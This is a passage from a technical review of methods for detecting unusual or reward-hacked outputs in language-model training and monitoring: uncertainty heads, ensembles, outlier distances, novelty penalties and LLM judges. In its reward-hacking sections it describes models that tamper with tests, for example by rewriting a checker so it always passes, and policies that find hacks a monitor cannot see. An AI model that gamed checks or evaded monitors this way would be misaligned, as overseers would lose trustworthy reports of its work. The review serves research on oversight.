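where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and the rejected response, I is the identity matrix and λ sets how uncertain the weights were at the start.

Suppose there are two features, detail and politeness, with λ = 1 and 99 training pairs. The responses in each pair differ by 1 in detail and are equally polite, so the diagonal entries of H are 100 for detail and 1 for politeness. A response with a detail of 3 and a politeness of 0 has an uncertainty of √(9/100) = 0.3. The uncertainty rises to √(9/1) = 3 for a response with a detail of 0 and a politeness of 3, because the training pairs contain no information about how much politeness should affect the score.

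This u measures how little evidence there is about preferences, which isn't quite the same as how unfamiliar a response is. Suppose every training response had a politeness of 3. An ordinary response with a detail of 1 would then have an uncertainty of about 3, while a rude one with the same detail and a politeness of 0 would have an uncertainty of 0.1, so the unfamiliar response would get the lower uncertainty. Subtracting the average training response from z first, or applying the formula to the difference between two responses, would prevent this. Real features number in the thousands and are much less tidy, but the example shows why a developer should test u on labelled OOD responses before using it to detect them.

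H also does not depend on which response raters preferred, since swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves it unchanged. So u depends only on where a response lies in feature space relative to the training pairs. If the language model gives a strange response ordinary features, u will be low however wrong the score is.

### How the methods compare

Besides the Bayesian head, *RewardUQ* tested an ensemble of 20 small heads that share one frozen network, an ensemble of eight lightly retrained versions of a network, and a method that gets 20 scores from one network by randomly switching off parts of it. The team trained on three datasets, each with between 62,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested on RewardBench. Each method gave every response an interval centred on r, whose width was proportional to u. A choice counted as confident if the two responses' intervals did not overlap. The paper's ranking score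 rewards confident correct choices and penalises confident mistakes.

The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on one of the three training sets. The network's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Heads on a frozen network did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs than when it was a general-purpose language model. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to their overconfidence.

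These tests show whether u is high when the model makes a mistake, which also happens on familiar responses that are hard to compare. They don't measure OOD detection. The team did not label any responses as familiar or unfamiliar, so a hit rate or an AUC can't be calculated.

The ranking score partly reflects accuracy as well as uncertainty. Under its formula, a model that expresses no uncertainty scores 0.40 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.62 if it is right 90% of the time. Some of the advantage of a good starting point may therefore come from better choices rather than from better knowledge of which choices are doubtful. However, the paper reports that a good starting point also improved the balance between confident correct choices and confident mistakes.

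### Errors that every member shares

In the table of padded and unfamiliar answers, the ensemble failed because its members had made the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how such shared errors affect an ensemble. Let each of K members have errors with variance σ², let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors, and assume that the members don't differ in how generously they score a whole prompt. Then

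- the variance of the mean score's error is σ²(1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K), and
- the expected disagreement, measured as the members' average squared distance from their mean, is σ²(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K.

The table gives the values for five members with σ = 1. The last column shows how many independent members would give an equally accurate mean.

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Equivalent independent members |
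|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

The error variance of the ensemble mean and the expected disagreement among members always add up to σ². For members of a given accuracy, more overlap in their errors therefore makes the mean less reliable and also reduces disagreement. Among these ensembles, the least reliable would look safest to a developer who treats low disagreement as a sign of safety. Adding members helps little, because when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean of infinitely many members is only as reliable as the mean of two independent ones.

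Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the members' scores alone can reveal a shared error. If all five members give a response a 6, its quality may be 6, or it may be 1 and every member overrated it by 5. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an answer key, or a further assumption about where the errors lie.

Earlier experiments, as Afrin and Shihab summarise them, found this problem in practice. Gleave and Irving (2022) used an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to send to raters, and this did no better than choosing at random. The uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, but the optimised model could still exploit faults shared by every member. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before preference training than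 when they differed only in that training. By that standard, 20 small heads on one frozen network are a weak design. If the network represents a strange response as an ordinary one, all 20 heads receive the same misleading input.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because the team used another learned model as a stand-in for true quality, and any noise in the stand-in looks like an error that all four models share. In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems, and five reward models chose among them. About 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. The ensemble's mean score selected a correct answer for 12 problems, the mean with a penalty for disagreement for 13, and the best single model for 9. Averaging all five models reliably reduced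 the inflation of the winning scores, compared with using one model at a time. The penalty for disagreement made no detectable difference to accuracy, but with so few correct answers to find, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

### Measuring distance in a compressed space

A reward model's internal features contain information that its scores lack, so the proof about scores doesn't rule out a detector that uses those features. Such a detector assumes that the reward model is less reliable on responses whose features are unlike those of ordinary responses, which is the kind of assumption the proof shows is needed.

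*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model, InfoRM, around such a test. InfoRM compresses each response into a short list of features and computes the score from that list alone. Training rewards the model for predicting raters' choices and penalizes it for each bit of information the features keep about the response, so the features should keep only what matters to raters.

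The outlier test has four steps:

1. Collect ordinary responses from the fine-tuned model as it was before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of their compressed features.
2. For a new response with features s, compute the *Mahalanobis distance*, D = √((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ)), which measures the departure from the mean relative to how much ordinary responses vary in that direction.
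3. Convert D² to a p-value with the chi-squared distribution, which D² follows if the features of ordinary responses form a multidimensional bell curve.
4. Flag the response if p is below a threshold such as 0.01, and report the share of responses flagged.

For example, suppose two features are independent, and ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.1 on the second. A response 2 units from the mean on the first feature alone has a D of 2, while one 1 unit away on the second alone has a D of 10. With two features, p = e^(−D²/2), so the p-values are 0.14 and about 2 × 10⁻²². Only the second response is an outlier, because the threshold of 0.01 corresponds to a D of about 3.

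If the bell-curve assumption holds, the test wrongly flags 1% of ordinary responses. Real features may well have heavier tails, and the test would then flag more. A developer could avoid the assumption by setting the threshold from the distances of a separate set of ordinary responses.

Unlike the work on uncertainty, a study by Miao and colleagues examines detection. They trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and had GPT-4 label which responses showed common forms of reward hacking, such as excessive caution or redundancy. In plots of their reward model's internal features for all four models, the responses labelled as hacked lie much further from the ordinary ones than other responses do. They report the same pattern across 15 datasets. The pattern did not appear in the features of a standard reward model, so a developer would probably have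 to train a new reward model to use this test.

The labels limit what the plots can show. GPT-4 looked for known patterns, so it would label a response with a new kind of fault as normal. And if GPT-4 tended to call responses hacked because they read strangely, the plots would show only that two measures of strangeness agree, not that the distance finds responses with inflated scores.

The reference distribution here is the generator's usual output, not the reward model's training data. The team fine-tuned the language models on one collection of conversations and trained the reward model on separate comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. A response can therefore be typical of the fine-tuned model but of a kind absent from the reward model's training comparisons.

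Some departures leave the distance small. The persistent apologies in the opening section, for example, might each fall within the ordinary range, and a policy that has lost its variety may produce responses that all lie close to the centre. With 100 features, the D² of ordinary responses averages 100 and seldom falls below 65, so a long run of responses with a D² near zero would be very odd, like the run of 100 heads described earlier. Yet the test would give each of these responses a p-value near 1. Comparing the whole distribution of distances with the original one would reveal both changes.

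### Predicting the reward model's features

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a method called "caution" that works with an existing reward model. It adapts an exploration technique from reinforcement learning that gives an agent a bonus for reaching situations a small network predicts badly. The network should predict well only in situations like those it has trained on, so caution turns the bonus into a penalty for unfamiliar situations.

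The team took the features from the tenth layer of a frozen reward model and trained a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce them from the same text. The training data were up to 5,000 responses that the language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had written to problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. For a new response, the unfamiliarity score α is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features. Best-of-N selection then picks the response with the highest

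r − λα,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues treat the language model's own responses as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, but strictly the reference distribution is the generator's usual output on GSM8K. The predictor never learns whether an answer is correct or whether the reward model has scored it well.

The table shows the accuracy of the selected answers. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at N = 512. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K. The other two test sets are MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning.

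| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The reward model alone shows over-optimisation on all three sets, and the penalty reduces it on each. Yu and colleagues conclude that caution can detect OOD text effectively. But the experiment measures the accuracy of the selected answers, which could improve for reasons other than OOD detection.

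In the last column, selecting the most typical response and ignoring the reward model works almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the reward score to the penalty halves accuracy at N = 512. If the penalty detected only the responses on which the reward model fails, the reward score would still be useful for the rest. These results are more consistent with typical answers being correct more often than the ones this reward model scored highest.

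Formatting explains part of the penalty's benefit. The prompt asked for the final number after a row of hash signs. In one example, the reward model scored a long solution highest of 1,000 responses, even though the solution contained an algebra slip and ignored the requested format. With the penalty, it dropped to 996th place. According to the paper, the missing format probably made the response look unfamiliar. The paper also reports that for easier problems, most responses contain the right answer but some present it in the wrong format, and the penalty filters those out. A program that checked for the hash signs would catch the same fault, and the penalty might miss an algebra slip in a correctly formatted solution.

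However, unfamiliarity is useful here mainly when the features come from a network that has learned something about what makes responses good. The team repeated the GSM8K test with a target network whose weights were random, so its features had nothing to do with preferences or quality. In this run, the reward model alone scored 71.2% at N = 512. The best penalty based on the reward model's features raised that to 81.0%, while the best penalty based on random features raised it only to 74.9%.

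Predictors that copied the reward model's own architecture had about half the error of simpler ones on typical responses, but accuracy at N = 512 was lower, at 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2%. The paper suggests that a powerful predictor also reproduces the features of unfamiliar responses, which removes the signal that they are unfamiliar. A developer therefore can't choose a predictor by its training error and needs a test with known answers.

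### Good answers that look unusual

Neither caution nor distance in InfoRM's feature space uses information about whether an unusual answer is good. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for treating all OOD responses the same, and present caution as less conservative because it scores each response separately. The penalty can therefore differ between unusual responses, but it depends on how predictable a response's features are, not on how good the response is.

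The mathematical argument for caution avoids this problem by assumption. It represents responses as points in a space where the reward model is correct along familiar directions and wrong along the others, and it assumes that true quality depends only on the familiar directions. Under these conditions, the penalty's advantage over ordinary best-of-N selection grows roughly in proportion to √(log N). But in this model, unfamiliar features can't make a response better, so the unfamiliar proof about the square root of 2 could never earn credit for its approach. The mathematical model also doesn't reproduce the decline in quality that the experiments show, because true quality under ordinary best-of-N selection keeps rising in it, only more slowly than it could.

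Such a penalty suits school maths because each question has one right answer, the language model often finds it, and the standard solution is as good as any other. But if most responses share a mistake, the penalty favours the mistake. And for a request such as a new research idea, the best response may be one the model rarely writes.

InfoRM's compression could reduce the problem. If its features record that an argument is clear and complete but not which argument it is, the unfamiliar proof would lie close to ordinary good answers and avoid the penalty. But compression could also hide a new fault. If invented sources never affected raters' choices in the training data, nothing in training would push the model to keep information about whether a source exists, and a response full of invented sources could look ordinary.

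To measure how often the penalty wrongly removes sound answers, an experimenter could collect unusual answers that experts have judged sound or faulty and compare the removal rates for the two groups. Average accuracy on GSM8K cannot show this because it mostly reflects ordinary answers.

### Optimising against the penalty

As noted at the start, a penalty on novelty also favours responses that evade the detector. The opening section's worked example, in which 1 candidate in 100 is unfamiliar and poor, can show how much this matters. Now add a fairly good detector. Its unfamiliarity score averages 0 for familiar responses and 2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, which gives a d' of 2 and an AUC of 0.92. The developer subtracts this score from the reward. Approximately:

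| N | Unfamiliar response wins, no penalty | Unfamiliar response wins, with penalty | Average true quality, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 32% | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | nearly always | 82% | −0.3 |

At N = 1,000, the penalty roughly doubles average true quality, from about 1 to 2. But it only delays over-optimisation, because a larger sample is more likely to include a badly overrated response that looks ordinary to the detector. Tripling the penalty keeps out almost all unfamiliar responses at N = 1,000, but average quality drops back to about 1 because selection then mostly favours responses that look ordinary.

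Caution held up well in Yu and colleagues' tests. Selecting by the penalty alone lost only about one percentage point on GSM8K between the best N and N = 512. But N = 512 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 5.2, and Gao and colleagues went as far as N = 60,000. Best-of-N also only chooses among responses the language model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes what the model writes and could teach it to produce text with easily predicted features.

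Miao and colleagues used their distance as a penalty in reinforcement learning, which is a harder test. GPT-4 compared responses from two Llama2-7B policies, one trained with the penalty and one trained with InfoRM alone. On helpfulness prompts, the penalised policy won 28% of comparisons and lost 24%, with the rest tied. On harmlessness prompts, it won 39% and lost 16%. Against a policy trained with the usual KL penalty instead, it won 57% and lost 13% on helpfulness, and won 30% and lost 24% on harmlessness. So training against the distance did not make the responses worse in GPT-4's comparisons, and it seems to have restricted the policy less than a KL penalty does.

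These comparisons measure response quality, not whether the distance still separates hacked responses from ordinary ones after the policy has trained against it. The same paper proposes using the share of outliers to monitor training and decide when to stop. If the distance is also part of the reward, a falling share may mean that the policy has stopped hacking or that it has found hacks that leave the compressed features unchanged. A developer who wants to use the share of outliers as a warning needs to keep the distance out of the reward or check a sample of unflagged responses by other means.

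## Can a language model detect such outputs when it is asked to?

Instead of building a detector, a developer can ask a language model whether an output is out-of-distribution. If the answer is wrong, the model's internal states may not distinguish out-of-distribution outputs from in-distribution ones, or they may distinguish the two in a way the answer doesn't reflect. Laubrock designed a study to tell these failures apart. It uses human writing as the reference distribution, a rough stand-in for a model's training data.

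### The model's states and the model's answer

Each layer of a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers for each position in a prompt. A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts some property of the text from one of these lists, by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. A researcher fits the weights to labelled examples, then tests the probe on new texts. If it works, the numbers contain information about the property, although the model may not use that information.

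Laubrock tested six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each came as a base model and as a post-trained version, which its developers had turned into an assistant. The texts were German:

- 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, of which students wrote 61 and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the rest
- 103 segments of local newspaper articles and of GPT-5.4's versions of them
- 119 summaries of textbook chapters, each paired with a summary by ChatGPT

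The prompt presented a text and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. Laubrock gave each text a graded score instead of counting verdicts. The score was the model's log-odds, the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". The AUC of these scores converts to d' by the formula given earlier.

The table shows median values of d'. Both versions of each model saw the same plain prompt.

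| Texts | Word-frequency classifier | Probes | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.7 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Newspaper segments | above 3 | 2.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Textbook summaries | above 3 | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The probes separated AI text from human text well, but the models' answers mostly did not, and in many cases the models tended to rate the human text as more AI-like. After post-training, for example, Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 between GPT-5.4's newspaper segments and the human ones.

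Post-training lowered d' by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average fell in all six model families, though only slightly in two of them. The average drop was 0.29 when two other wordings of the prompt were included. Individual results depended heavily on the wording, with only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type getting worse under all three prompts. Post-training therefore tended to lower d' in these models, but a developer could not assume that it would do so in any particular one.

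The probe results don't establish that the models could identify who had written the texts but didn't report it. The probes were trained on labelled examples of the same type of text, while the models were given no examples. Counting words worked at least as well as probing, so the probes may have picked up only vocabulary and style. The signs of AI authorship also differed between text types. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments in the Gemma and Qwen models and applied them to the chats, d' was about −0.5, so the models may have had no general sign of AI writing to report.

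Adding 16 labelled examples to the prompt reliably improved d' in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. But the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the whole decline.

When judging the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and difficult sentences as signs of AI. But the students' messages contained more long words and adjectives than the AI messages, which Claude and GPT-5.4 had written to sound like a private group chat. Laubrock suggests that the models had learned a stereotype of formal AI prose from an earlier generation of chatbots. People made a similar mistake with GPT-5's answers in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

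### Larger models rank better than they answer

Current commercial models may do better than these small models. In the pilot described earlier, four commercial models labelled few of the AI chat messages "AI", and neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.4 recognised more than 14% of its own messages. The larger models' confidence ratings were more informative than their labels. Depending on the prompt, the AUC was 0.53 to 0.73 for GPT-5.4, 0.63 to 0.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 0.90 for Opus. People in a separate experiment reached 0.82 on the chat messages, a d' of about 1.3.

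With a good prompt, the best model ranked the messages about as well as people did, even though its yes-or-no answers were poor. Anyone using a language model as a judge should ask for graded ratings and set the threshold using texts whose source is known.

### What post-training changes

Laubrock also looked for where post-training does its damage by copying internal states from one version of a model into another. On the textbook summaries, the model Apertus had a d' of 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and −0.04 afterwards. Giving the fine-tuned version the base model's states for the words of the summary, halfway through the network, made no real difference (d' was −0.11). Giving it the base model's states for the question and the answer cue, which came after the summary, restored d' to 0.41.

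OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By the middle of the network, the decline came from how the model used the text when processing the question, rather than from how it represented the text. In the lower layers of Apertus, however, the hidden states for the text accounted for part of the decline.

Post-training can also correct a model's judgements. In a test that used public data so that other researchers could repeat it, the models judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. This test has no reference distribution and does not measure whether models can detect unusual outputs. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model. But the Apertus base model's answers had a d' of −0.88, apparently because it based them on whether the city and the country belonged together and ignored the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, its d' was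 4.54, the highest value the test allowed. OLMo 2's d' rose from 0.80 to 3.36. Two other base models already made no mistakes.

The fine-tuning data may explain why OLMo 2 got better at judging truth but worse at judging authorship. The data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock's keyword search found none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. This is only a correlation, and the search may have missed requests with unexpected wording.

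### Two thousand labelled judgements

To test the influence of training directly, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations from its original fine-tuning data. Some versions were also trained on 1,994 judgements of whether a human or an AI wrote German news articles, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the d' of each version's answers.

| Test texts | No judgements added | Random labels | Correct labels |
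|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correctly labeled news made the model an excellent judge of news and a fairly good judge of textbook summaries, even though other AI models had written those test texts, but it made the model worse than chance on the chats. Simple word-frequency classifiers trained on the same news also did worse than chance on the chats, with a d' of about −0.5, so the reversal comes from the texts, because features that marked AI writing in the news marked human writing in the chats. The fine-tuned model's ratings of individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the scores of a probe fitted to news, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels.

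The study shows how a judge can fail on unfamiliar material. A developer who tested this judge on held-out news would have seen almost perfect results and no sign that its ratings of chats were backwards. The study doesn't explain why OLMo 2's official post-training lowered d'. That training used about 940,000 conversations, and the small version without added judgements did not reproduce the decline.

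### Telling the judge how common AI text is

As with human raters, a stated base rate should change a language model's threshold but not its ability to tell the texts apart. Laubrock added a sentence saying that about 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-generated. Raising the stated rate from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24 it could hardly move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. Sensitivity (d') changed by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

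Even changing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average and d' by 0.16. The OLMo 2 base model labeled 89% of the chats as AI with one order and none with the other. A judge's rate of yes answers under a single prompt therefore reveals little about its ability or the texts.

When 20% of texts are by AI, the odds that a given text is by AI are 1 to 4 before anyone reads it. At 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, or 16 times as high. An ideal judge would therefore raise its log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text, which gives a natural benchmark for the size of the base-rate effect.

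The base models' log-odds shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the sixth, OLMo 3 Think, shifted by 1.21. A shift of 0.18 multiplies the odds by 1.2, and a shift of 10.93 multiplies them by about 56,000. The shift in the post-trained models also varied from text to text, so it was not purely a change of threshold.

Some of this overreaction arises because post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general. Relative to how much scores varied between texts, post-training increased the effect of the stated share less, and in OLMo 3 Think it reduced the effect. Wording also mattered, as naming the human share first cut the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B from 10.65 to 5.61.

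A developer who knows the base rate could leave it out of the prompt and adjust the threshold afterwards. Adjusting the threshold would affect every text equally, whereas the same sentence about the base rate in a prompt can have a weak or an enormous effect depending on the model.

### Judges told what to look for

Language models do much better when the prompt describes a particular fault. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined public datasets of reward hacking. Reward hacking here means satisfying any test or metric without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to solve an arithmetic puzzle might rewrite the checking function so that it always reports success.

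Six models judged 5,021 transcripts from six datasets, and about half of the transcripts contained a reward hack. The prompt defined reward hacking, listed examples such as tampering with tests and flattering evaluators, and asked for a probability from 0 to 100. The test compared hacks with responses labelled clean, so a hack did not have to be rare under any reference distribution.

| Judge | AUC, all transcripts pooled | AUC, average of the six datasets | AUC, MALT and TRACE | AUC, other four datasets |
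|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 0.878 | 0.978 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 0.902 | 0.978 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 0.791 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 0.871 | 0.805 |

The sixth judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, had a pooled AUC of 0.960, but its provider withdrew it before it had judged the MALT transcripts.

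Pooling the datasets can inflate a judge's AUC, because it also compares obvious hacks from one dataset with obviously clean responses from another. Averaging the AUCs of the separate datasets avoids this. The averages are slightly lower than the pooled AUCs for the best judges, but higher for GPT-5 Nano.

MALT and TRACE contain long sessions in which a model uses software tools. The AUC of the four stronger judges in the table was 8 to 12 points lower on these two datasets than on the others, and the share of hacks they caught at the same threshold was 25 to 28 percentage points lower. GPT-5 Nano did better on these two than on the others. Quan and colleagues point out that the datasets also differed in length, type of task, kind of hack and method of labelling, so tool use may not be the cause. Still, a developer who monitors AI agents would have to check long sessions with tools.

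A common shortcut for long transcripts is to have a model pick out suspicious excerpts and then judge only those. On a set of 800 transcripts, this lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUC from 0.977 to only 0.958 when it picked its own excerpts, but to 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano picked them. The shortcut is probably riskier for unforeseen faults, since the first model may discard evidence that it doesn't flag as suspicious.

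### A named fault is not an unfamiliar output

A judge looking for reward hacking checks a text against a description, while noticing an unfamiliar output requires knowing what is usual. The two tasks can have opposite answers. If a model rewrites its tests in half of its sessions, doing so is usual for that model, but the judge should flag it every time. The judge should pass the proof about the square root of 2, which is unfamiliar but isn't reward hacking. If a chatbot begins to answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked, a judge prompted to look for gaming and tampering has little reason to object.

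High scores on known hacks are therefore only weak evidence that the judges would detect unforeseen faults. The judges' training data may also have included descriptions of similar tricks, which would make these hacks familiar to them.

Fine-tuning on some datasets did not always improve detection on another, even when the datasets used the same name for the fault. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. The model also gave some wrong answers with much higher confidence, and the average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, rose from 0.55 to 1.37.

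Detection suffered more when the format changed. After training on free-form transcripts, the model had an AUC of 0.997 on new free-form transcripts but 0.445 on multiple-choice items, below the untrained model's 0.587. After training on multiple-choice items, it had an AUC of 0.999 on those and 0.492 on the transcripts. As with Laubrock's chats, detection was nearly perfect on the kind of material used in training and no better than chance on a different kind.

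Neither Laubrock nor Quan and colleagues asked a language model how different a new reply is from several of the chatbot's usual ones, which is the more direct question suggested earlier for human raters.

### Recognising their own output

A model that could recognise its own writing might also be able to detect replies that are unlike it. In-distribution here means the generator's usual output, but tests usually compare that output with text by other models rather than with strange replies by the same model.

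The results conflict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews three earlier studies. The first found some ability in several models, the second found that models simply chose the answer they considered best, and the third found that only some models performed clearly above chance. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded at tasks on which its base model did poorly.

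In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether they had written each of 1,000 texts. Each model had written 100 of them, so always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. Mean accuracy was 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500. When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

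Bai and colleagues conclude that the models consistently fail to recognise themselves, but the figures are better evidence that the models strongly favour certain answers than that they lack the ability. On the yes-or-no question, a judge with a d' of 1 and no bias towards either answer would be right only 69% of the time, also well short of 90%. When the models picked the author from a list, at least 94% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. A judge that always names GPT-4.1 scores 10%, however well it can tell the texts apart. In one explanation for leaning towards "no", GPT-5 said that claiming authorship without being certain would be unwise, which is a reason to require strong evidence before answering "yes".

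A model's next-token probabilities can differ between its own text and other models' text, even when it isn't asked who wrote the text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five post-trained models their own and each other's responses to the same 20 prompts. They measured the entropy of each model's next-token predictions, which is low when the predictions are confident. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own responses. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no such gap.

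Post-training thus seems to help a model distinguish its own text from other models' text, but in Laubrock's study it made models worse at distinguishing AI text from human text. These results don't conflict, because the tasks are different. The entropy figures are averages over many responses, so they don't measure how reliably a developer could classify a single response.

The closest thing to noticing an unusual output comes from another experiment by G. and Lindsey. They wrote the opening of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's reply themselves, for example asking it to think of a food and starting its answer with "Haggis is". They told the model to finish the answer and then report whether someone had supplied the beginning. Short openings reliably triggered detection in five of the eight topic areas tried, and in those five the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

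The report depended on what the model had been about to generate. Replacing its stored states for the question with those from a request to describe haggis lowered the probability to below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. The model seems to have compared the text with a topic set before it began writing. This comparison occurred only when the model had to give a verdict, and it was separate from the internal signals linked to entropy.

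This ability is of limited use to an overseer. The experiment covered one model and a few simple prompts, and the instructions named the fault to look for. A separate judge that reads only the transcript has no record of what the first model was about to say. Further training that changes a chatbot's replies probably changes its plans too, so a reply that would have been very unusual for the old version could match the new version's plans exactly.

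## What would count as reliable when unusual outputs are rare?

Most of the experiments used roughly equal numbers of OOD and in-distribution items. In everyday use, OOD outputs may be one in a hundred or one in many thousands, and even an evaluator with a respectable d' can then be wrong nearly every time it flags something. How much this matters depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, which depends on what the developer does with a flag.

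### Mostly false alarms

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are OOD relative to its usual output, so that 10,000 replies include 100 OOD ones.

| Evaluator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | OOD replies caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' = 1, no leaning | 69% | 31% | 69 | about 3,050 | 2% |
| Energy score on translated responses | 95% | 71% | 95 | about 7,000 | 1.3% |
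| d' = 2, cautious | 37% | 1% | 37 | 99 | 27% |
| d' = 4, very cautious | 82% | 0.1% | 82 | 10 | 89% |

The share of flags that are right is πH / (πH + (1 − π)F), where π is the base rate, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Equivalently, a flag multiplies the odds that a reply is OOD by H/F. At a base rate of 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99, so a flag is more likely right than wrong only if H is more than 99 times F. For the first evaluator in the table, H is 2.2 times F.

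Even for the best evaluator in the table, the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate. If one reply in 10,000 were OOD, only about 8% of that evaluator's flags would be correct, with its d' and threshold unchanged.

### Where the threshold should be

The ideal observer described earlier flags a reply s when its likelihood ratio p(s)/q(s) is high enough. To minimise the expected cost of errors, it should flag s when

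p(s)/q(s) > ((1 − π)/π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Equivalently, if a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, it should flag any reply with a probability of being OOD above 1/(1 + k). With bell curves of equal width, the best criterion c is the natural logarithm of the right-hand side divided by d'. At a base rate of 1%, this gives:

| Cost of a miss | Caught, d' = 1 | Flags right, d' = 1 | Caught, d' = 4 | Flags right, d' = 4 |
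|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false alarm | almost none | about half | 80% | 91% |
| 10 times a false alarm | 4% | 12% | 92% | 65% |
| 99 times a false alarm | 69% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an evaluator with a d' of 1 should flag only about two in every 100,000 OOD replies, which makes it useless. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the same evaluator should flag almost a third of all replies, and about 98% of those flags will be wrong. A low share of correct flags therefore doesn't prove that someone set the threshold badly.

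### Why people miss rare targets

People change their threshold for reporting a target when targets become rare, even without being asked. This evidence comes from visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in a picture of a suitcase, so it involves no reference distribution of AI outputs. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did.

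*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, observers searched for targets present in about half the trials and for rarer targets, usually present in 2 to 5%. The criterion c was 1.8 standard deviations higher for rare targets (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), while d' did not change reliably. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough usable data.

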